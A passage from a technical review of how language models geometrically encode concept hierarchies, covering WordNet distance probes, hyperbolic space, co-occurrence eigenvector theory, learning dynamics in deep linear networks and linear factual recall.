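Subtracting "trout" from "robin" gives (1, −1, 1, −1), whose squared length is 4. The path from robin to trout, through bird, animal and fish, also has four links. The two numbers match for any pair, because the links both items share cancel out and each remaining link adds 1 to the squared distance. An item's squared length equals its depth.

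Park and colleagues' theorem implies only part of this pattern. Steps down a single branch are perpendicular, so their squared lengths add, but the theorem doesn't require steps to different siblings to be perpendicular. In the earlier two-dimensional example, the squared distance from "animal" to each child is 4, but the squared distance between the children is 16, not the 8 that perpendicular steps would give.

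An exact fit needs one dimension per link, which is too many for a large tree, but an approximate fit needs far fewer because random directions in high dimensions are nearly perpendicular. For example, if each link has a random direction of length 1 in 200 dimensions, the squared distance between items ten links apart averages 10, with a standard deviation of about 0.95.

The guarantee applies only to trees, and some hierarchies aren't trees. For example, if two parents have three children together and only parent-child links count, the siblings are two links from each other, and so are the parents. If all the other squared distances match the number of links, the squared distance between the parents can be at most 4/3, when it should be 2. *Polar probe linearly decodes semantic structures from LLMs* (2026), which uses distances to detect links that a text describes, gives family trees as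 an example of a structure its method can't represent accurately. Parts of WordNet pose the same problem because some of its categories have more than one parent.

### Recovering WordNet distances

John Hewitt and Christopher Manning introduced a probe for such distances in 2019 to study grammar. Their probe looks for a matrix B such that

‖B(hᵢ − hⱼ)‖² ≈ the number of links between items i and j,

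where hᵢ and hⱼ are hidden states. A companion probe matches ‖Bhᵢ‖² to an item's depth. *Introducing Orthogonal Constraint in Structural Probes* (2020) gives the training objective, which is to minimise the average gap between the two sides. The map B is linear, although the squared distance computed from it isn't.

In *Emergence of Phonemic, Syntactic, and Semantic Representations in Artificial Neural Networks*, Orhan, Diego-Simón and colleagues (2026) applied the distance probe to 35,352 WordNet nouns and noun phrases. They mapped hidden states to 200 dimensions and, for words left out of training, compared the resulting distances with path lengths in WordNet. The score is a rank correlation, which is 1 if the probe puts all the distances in the right order and about 0 if it orders them at random.

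The best layer of Pythia 1.4B scored 0.29, and the best layer of Llama 2 13B scored 0.41. Scores rose with size among the Pythia models and levelled off among the larger Llama models. Middle layers scored higher than the first or last ones, so the model's processing adds information that the probe can't extract from the initial token vectors.

These correlations are well below what a faithful copy of the tree would give. A two-dimensional version of the probe, fitted to the mammals in Pythia 1.4B, separated the largest groups but didn't recover the exact links. Orhan and colleagues also question whether path length is the right target, since there is little reason for a model to represent the distance between "dog" and "river" as precisely as the one between "dog" and "cat". They trained another probe only to put linked items closer together than unlinked ones, and it recovered the links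 better.

Path length also depends heavily on depth. If two nouns have depths a and b, and their closest shared ancestor has depth c, the path between them has a + b − 2c links. Most random pairs share an ancestor only near the top, where c is small, so the sum of the depths largely determines the distance. A probe that detected only how specific each noun is could therefore rank many of the distances roughly correctly. Comparing pairs with the same two depths would show whether the probe also detects which branch each noun is on.

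Shared words are another possible shortcut. "Dog" and "hunting dog", for example, are close in WordNet and share a word. Orhan and colleagues examined this in speech models and found that models trained on music, environmental sounds or French scored about as well as models trained on English speech. They conclude that most of the speech models' score comes from sound. The text models scored much higher than any of these, but a comparison with speech doesn't show how much a text model gains from repeated tokens. A probe given only the spelling would be a better control.

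Cowley and colleagues avoid fitted maps when comparing water words with temperatures, partly because these maps can show spurious structure in high dimensions. Even without fitting, shuffled labels gave a positive correlation, because two steps that share an endpoint resemble each other whatever the words mean. A similar control for the WordNet probe would train and test it on a tree of the same shape with the words shuffled. Leaving whole branches out of the fitting would test whether the map extends to parents it wasn't fitted on.

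### The case for curved space

Some researchers have proposed that hierarchies fit better in hyperbolic space, a curved space in which room grows exponentially with distance from the centre. A circle of radius 10 has a circumference of about 63 in a flat plane and about 69,000 in a hyperbolic plane with the standard curvature. The number of items in a branching tree also grows exponentially with depth, so even two hyperbolic dimensions can hold a large tree with little distortion.

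Ordinary distance in flat space can't match the link distances in a tree as small as one parent with three children. Each child is one link from the parent and two links from each of the other children, so the parent would have to lie exactly halfway between every pair of children, which is impossible. Squared distance avoids this problem, as the construction with perpendicular links shows. The argument for curvature is therefore strongest when a probe uses few dimensions or has to match unsquared distances.

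The evidence on is-a data comes mostly from vectors that researchers trained to be hyperbolic. Maximilian Nickel and Douwe Kiela trained such vectors on WordNet's nouns in 2017, and their five-dimensional vectors reproduced the hierarchy much better than flat vectors of the same size. Yuan He and colleagues (2024) retrained language models to place WordNet categories in hyperbolic space. Both studies show that curvature helps store a hierarchy compactly, but neither shows that ordinary language models use it. Boli Chen and colleagues (2021) fitted hyperbolic probes to an existing model, BERT, but studied grammar and sentiment rather than is-a links.

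Park and colleagues report no sign of hyperbolic geometry in their models, but none of their tests fits a curved space to the vectors. A compact format like hyperbolic geometry is less useful in a model with thousands of dimensions, and the model's final scoring step uses ordinary dot products.

If a hyperbolic probe outperformed a flat one, the result would be hard to interpret because the probe itself supplies the curvature. It maps the hidden states linearly and then measures distances with a hyperbolic formula, so a better score might mean only that the formula suits trees. The training objective can also affect the score, as the better results of Orhan and colleagues' second probe suggest. A fair comparison would give both probes the same objective and number of dimensions, and test them on shuffled trees and on branches left out of training. Even if the hyperbolic probe scored higher,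 the flat probe's score would still be the relevant measure of whether the hierarchy can be read linearly.

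## Why word statistics may produce hierarchical geometry

Park and colleagues derived the angles between category vectors from how those vectors should behave when used for steering. For example, steering a model towards "animal" should not change the relative odds of "robin" and "trout". In *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*, Andres Nava and Matthieu Wyart derive nearly the same angles from co-occurrence counts. Their starting point is that words close together in WordNet also tend to appear close together in text.

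### From word counts to vectors

Let Pᵢ be the frequency of word i and Pᵢⱼ the frequency with which words i and j appear near each other. If texts scattered words at random, Pᵢⱼ would equal PᵢPⱼ. Nava and Wyart give each pair the score

Mᵢⱼ = 2(Pᵢⱼ − PᵢPⱼ) / (Pᵢⱼ + PᵢPⱼ),

which is 0 for pairs that occur together as often as chance predicts, 1 for pairs that do so three times as often, and never more than 2. They counted pairs up to 16 words apart in English Wikipedia, giving closer pairs more weight. For two words d links apart in WordNet, the average score was roughly

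f(d) = 1.967 · exp(−1.235d).

Each extra link divides the score by about 3.4. Words one link apart occur together about 1.8 times as often as chance predicts, while words four links apart do so only about 1.4% more often than chance. The decline also appears among pairs whose closest shared ancestors have the same depth, so it isn't just a side effect of close pairs having more specific shared ancestors.

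These scores largely determine the vectors of word2vec, a 2013 method that trains static word vectors to predict nearby words. Training produces vectors whose dot products approximately match the scores, wᵢ · wⱼ ≈ Mᵢⱼ. Nava and Wyart compute such vectors directly from M, without training. If the scores depend only on the number of links, the tree determines the whole arrangement of the vectors.

### How the main directions split the tree

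The main directions of variation come from the eigenvectors of M. An eigenvector gives each word a weight such that multiplying the list of weights by M only rescales it, by a factor called the eigenvalue. The weights show where the words lie along one direction, and the eigenvalue shows how much they spread out along it.

Both theorems assume that the score depends only on the number of links and that every word above the bottom level has exactly two children. (They extend to any other fixed number of children.) The first theorem states that M then has a complete set of eigenvectors of two kinds:

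- A depth pattern gives the same weight to all words at the same depth.
- A split pattern belongs to one branching point. It gives opposite weights to the two branches below that point and zero to all other words. Within a branch, words at the same depth have the same weight.

The reason is symmetry. "Oak" is as far from "bird" as from "fish", so opposite weights on those two words cancel out at "oak".

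The second theorem also assumes that f is positive and falls with distance. The largest eigenvalue then belongs to a depth pattern whose weights are all positive. At each branching point, the strongest split pattern gives one whole branch positive weights and the other negative weights. Its eigenvalue is at least as large as that of any split pattern at a branching point further down. The main directions therefore separate broad branches before narrow ones.

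A tree of seven words shows how this works. "Organism" is the parent of "plant" and "animal", "plant" is the parent of "flower" and "tree", and "animal" is the parent of "bird" and "fish". The fitted formula gives these scores:

| Links between two words | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score f | 1.967 | 0.572 | 0.166 | 0.048 | 0.014 |

The bird–fish split gives "bird" a weight of 1, "fish" −1 and the other words 0. Multiplying by M turns the weight of "bird" into f(0) − f(2) = 1.967 − 0.166 = 1.801, and the weight of "fish" into −1.801. The other words stay at 0 because each is equally far from "bird" and "fish". The eigenvalue is therefore about 1.80, as it is for the flower–tree split.

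For the plant–animal split, let the weights be a for "plant", b for "flower" and "tree", −a for "animal", −b for "bird" and "fish", and 0 for "organism". Multiplying by M gives

- for "plant": a[f(0) − f(2)] + 2b[f(1) − f(3)] = 1.801a + 1.047b
- for "flower": a[f(1) − f(3)] + b[f(0) + f(2) − 2f(4)] = 0.524a + 2.105b.

If the eigenvalue is λ, these must equal λa and λb. Eliminating a and b leaves

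(λ − 1.801)(λ − 2.105) = 1.047 × 0.524,

or λ² − 3.906λ + 3.242 = 0, whose solutions are 2.71 and 1.20. For the larger one, b is 0.87 times a, so "plant", "flower" and "tree" all fall on the same side.

The number 1.801 appears in both calculations because "plant" and "animal" are siblings, just as "bird" and "fish" are. In the plant–animal split, the lower-level words reinforce the contrast and raise the eigenvalue to 2.71.

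The seven eigenvalues are 3.47, 2.71, 1.80, 1.80, 1.73, 1.20 and 1.06. Three of them (3.47, 1.73 and 1.06) belong to depth patterns, and 1.20 belongs to a weaker plant–animal pattern in which "plant" has the opposite sign to its children. The order from coarse to fine therefore holds for the strongest split at each branching point, but not for the whole list.

### Tests on word2vec and Gemma

Because the bird–fish and flower–tree splits have equal eigenvalues, any mixture of them is also an eigenvector, and noise in real data determines which mixture appears. Nava and Wyart therefore compared the subspace spanned by the top k theoretical eigenvectors with the subspace spanned by the top k eigenvectors from the data. They used the overlap measure that Sakata and colleagues had used for their maps, in which a score of 1 means the subspaces are identical. They sampled 15-word trees from WordNet,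 up to 5,000 trees for each of 21 top words.

The overlap was well above that for shuffled labels, both in the word2vec-style vectors and in the whitened unembedding vectors of Gemma 2B. It was also higher than in a stricter control that shuffled only the 15 vectors within each tree, which rules out the explanation that the words merely resemble each other as a group. With smaller trees of seven words, the researchers could test 144 top words, and for most of them the overlap was still higher than in the stricter control.

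They also applied Park and colleagues' test to artificial vectors whose dot products follow f. The step from parent to child was nearly perpendicular to the parent's vector, as in Gemma, although the cosines varied more. With randomly chosen parents, the cosines moved away from zero. The distances come from WordNet, so the two fitted numbers, 1.967 and 1.235, are the only information from text in these vectors. This shows that a decline in similarity with distance in the tree is enough to produce the near-perpendicular steps.

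Simple averages help to explain why. For 100 perpendicular word vectors, half of them in the child category, averaging separate 70% samples for parent and child gave a cosine of about −0.24 between the parent vector and the difference, child minus parent. If the words are instead 50 kinds of bird and 50 kinds of fish, with dot products of f(2) within each group and f(4) between the groups, the parent's squared length is about 0.116 and its dot product with the child is about 0.108, so the cosine rises to −0.07. When the words are similar to each other, it matters less which of them each sample contains.

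### Does the geometry exist because it is useful?

Nava and Wyart conclude that the organisation "may be useful for function, but is not driven by it." Their results undermine the argument based only on the angles. If vectors built from a tree and two fitted numbers pass the test, passing it is not evidence that a model has a special mechanism for handling categories.

But the results don't rule out a role for usefulness in Gemma. Training rewards Gemma for predicting the next token, and word statistics help it do so. The model could have learned this geometry from word statistics because the geometry improves predictions, in which case both explanations would be right. A more direct test would be to train models on altered text in which, for example, fish words appear mostly among plant words but the sentences still call fish animals.

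The theory also covers relations other than is-a, since "dolphin" often occurs with "sea" as well as with "mammal". The co-occurrence score is the same in both directions, so it doesn't distinguish a parent from a child, and only the depth patterns separate words higher in the hierarchy from lower ones.

The theory doesn't cover most of the evidence on LHE. Nava and Wyart tried to keep only words with one clear sense, and each word had to be a single token in Gemma's vocabulary. The theory therefore doesn't explain how context changes a word's vector or how a model builds a vector for a name like "Babe Ruth". The researchers tested only one middle layer each of Gemma 2B and Llama 3.2 1B, with the bare word as input. The overlap there was still above the controls but much weaker, though it might be stronger with other layers or prompts. Merullo and colleagues found that co-occurrence predicts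 which relations have good LREs, but that correlation doesn't explain how the layers produce the linear structure.

### Networks that learn broad distinctions first

Some data other than word counts also favour broad distinctions. In *A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks*, Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2018) studied a network that receives an item, such as a canary, and learns to predict its properties. The network multiplies its input by two matrices in succession, with no nonlinear steps, so they could calculate exactly how its weights change during training.

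Their example has four items: a canary, a salmon, an oak and a rose. In a slightly extended version, all four grow, the two animals move, the two plants have roots, and each item has one property of its own. The singular value decomposition of the table of items and properties gives four patterns. The pattern common to all the items has a strength of √7, or about 2.65. The animal–plant distinction has a strength of √3, or about 1.73, and the canary–salmon and oak–rose distinctions each have a strength of 1.

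If s is a pattern's strength in the data and a is the strength the network has learned so far, a grows at a rate proportional to a(s − a). Growth is slow at first, then fast, then slow again. Starting from a small value ε, the network needs a time of about

(τ/s) ln(s/ε)

to learn the pattern, where τ sets the overall speed. With ε = 0.001, the animal–plant distinction takes about 4.3τ and the finer ones 6.9τ. In a network with only one matrix, the factor 1/s disappears and the times are 7.5τ and 6.9τ, so the broad distinction no longer comes first. The order therefore depends on the depth of the network as well as on the data.

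After the two-matrix network has learned the broad distinction but before it has learned the finer ones, it makes similar predictions for all animals. Its prediction that a salmon can fly strengthens for a time and then weakens. Saxe and colleagues compare this to young children's false beliefs, such as that worms have bones.

They also calculated when a network can pick out a category from noisy data. Suppose that Kₒ of Nₒ items tend to share K_f of N_f properties. The network learns the category only if

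SNR × KₒK_f / √(NₒN_f)

is greater than 1, where SNR measures how much more common the shared properties are inside the category than elsewhere. With 1,000 items, 1,600 properties and an SNR of 1, a category of 40 items with 40 shared properties is large enough. An arbitrary grouping, such as red things that can't swim, has few properties in common and would normally fall below the threshold. This gives a reason why a network should favour "dog" over an invented parent category, even if a linear probe could fit both.

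In the theory of Saxe and colleagues, an item's position along a direction is its weight in the pattern multiplied by the square root of the learned strength. The word2vec-style vectors of Nava and Wyart follow the same rule, with eigenvalues as the strengths. The main difference is that Saxe and colleagues' network is trained on a list of correct properties for every item, whereas a language model has to learn them from text.

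### A subject's vector as the sum of its facts

Neither theory deals with individual facts, such as a person's occupation. In *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers*, Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2026) asked how a small transformer can memorise one answer for each combination of N subjects and R relations. They proved that a single layer is enough if each subject has a vector of 6R log₂N + 1 numbers, or 1,153 numbers for 4,096 subjects and 16 relations.

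In their construction, a subject's vector is a sum of R parts, one for each answer, and each part has its own block of coordinates. A small network then selects the block for the relation in the question. If v is one number in a block, always 1 or −1, the network computes

ReLU(v − p) − ReLU(−v − p),

where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The penalty p is 0 for the requested block, so v passes through unchanged. It is at least 2 for every other block, which makes both terms zero. The facts sit in the subject's vector, and the network only needs to know how to select.

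Ravfogel and colleagues then trained one-layer transformers on random facts to see whether they would learn a similar solution. With 16 relations, the transformers memorised every fact using vectors of 128 numbers, compared with 512 when the researchers fixed the subjects' vectors at random values. For each relation, a linear map recovered the answers almost perfectly from the learned vectors of subjects not used to fit it. This was a strict test because each subject had a different answer within a relation, so the correct answers were also absent from the data used to fit the map.

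In another experiment, the researchers froze the network, drew a new set of facts, and used the linear maps to calculate subject vectors that would encode them. The network answered many of the new questions correctly without further training, so it had learned a general way of selecting answers. Its errors when the vectors were too short to hold every fact were consistent with this explanation. With 48 numbers per vector, accuracy was 59%, and 84% of the errors were correct answers to a different question about the same subject.

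Random facts contain no hierarchy, but the same kind of sum would produce one if the answers were categories. A city's vector could be the sum of one vector for its country and another for its continent, much like the earlier construction with a separate direction for every link. Cities in the same country would then be close together because they share more facts.

The researchers also looked for linearly readable facts in five pretrained models. They compiled 4,610 entities and 42 relations with help from Anthropic's Claude. For each relation, they fitted an affine map of rank at most 512 from the subject's hidden state to the unembedding vector of the answer's first token. The table shows how often the correct token ranked first in the whole vocabulary for held-out subjects, using the best layer for each model and entity type.

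| Model | People | Companies | Buildings | Films | Programming languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 58% | 52% | 49% | 33% | 48% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 62% | 47% | 37% | 34% | 45% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 65% | 51% | 46% | 40% | 48% |
| Qwen3 14B | 66% | 59% | 59% | 46% | 55% |
| Phi-4 | 66% | 50% | 45% | 37% | 47% |

The maps did worse on the vectors entering the first layer, so later layers evidently add to what a linear map can recover. On a separate, human-curated set of facts that the models got right, the maps ranked the right token first 53% to 55% of the time in three models. Always giving the most common answer would have scored 14% to 18%.

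These figures average over many relations, and only a few, such as a person's occupation or a building's type, resemble is-a. The researchers excluded test subjects from the fitting data but not test answers, so a map could do well by assigning new members to known categories. They also did not edit the pretrained models, so the evidence for a selecting network comes only from the small transformers.

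Chains of facts are harder to store in this way. Ravfogel and colleagues considered questions with k steps, such as "Who is the mother of the wife of x?" In their constructions, a model that answers without writing out the intermediate answers needs either a network whose width grows with N × R or vectors whose length grows with Rᵏ. If it writes out each intermediate answer, it can start again from that answer's own vector, and the required size stays close to that for a single step. LHE's chains also start again at each step. These size requirements may not apply to hierarchies, where many children share one parent.

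### What models with the same predictions must share

Two models can assign the same probability to every next token and still have different vectors. Marconato, Lachapelle and colleagues (2024) asked in *All or None* whether a linear property found in one such model must also exist in the other.

Suppose the third number in every unembedding vector is zero. Then the third number in the last hidden state has no effect on the predictions, and another model could replace it with anything, even a complicated nonlinear function of the original. The researchers proved that two models make identical predictions exactly when an invertible linear map connects the parts of their vectors that affect predictions. This holds even if the two models' vectors have different lengths.

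They define linearity for a relation as follows. Let f(s) be the last-layer hidden state after a text s, such as "dolphin", and let f(s, q) be the state after s and a question q, such as "is a kind of". The model represents q linearly if there are a matrix A and a vector a such that

f(s, q) = A f(s) + a

for every text s, at least in the directions that matter for the candidate answers. The probe in *Relational Linear Properties in Language Models* comes from this definition.

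The main theorem is that if one model has this property, so does every model with the same predictions, provided that the property involves only the parts of the vectors that affect predictions. This condition holds if the hidden states and the differences between unembedding vectors each span all the available dimensions.

Ordinary angles don't have to match, because an invertible linear map can change them. Angles between whitened unembedding vectors do have to match if those vectors span all the dimensions. The dot product of two whitened vectors is

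(γ₁ − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (γ₂ − μ),

and it stays the same when an invertible matrix multiplies every unembedding vector. Park and colleagues' measurements would then give the same result in any two such models, which is another argument for whitening.

The theorem doesn't explain why a model becomes linear, a question Marconato and colleagues leave to future work. It covers only the last layer of models with the same vocabulary, so it can't show that Llama and Gemma must share a property. In plots of whole vectors, researchers regularly find parallel steps, such as those from "easy" to "easiest" and from "lucky" to "luckiest", but the theorem guarantees them only within the parts of the vectors that affect predictions. Marconato and colleagues suggest that the architecture or the training method may make some of the possible models more likely than others.

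*When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* (Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues, 2025) proves that the average KL divergence between two models' predictions can be arbitrarily small even when no linear map connects their hidden states. The proof uses very long unembedding vectors, which make a model almost certain of every answer. A second model can then swap the answers' unembedding vectors and move each input's hidden state along with its answer, which barely changes the probabilities. Nielsen and colleagues also found that some image classifiers had dissimilar vectors despite performing about equally well. In experiments on artificial data, wider networks learned more similar vectors.
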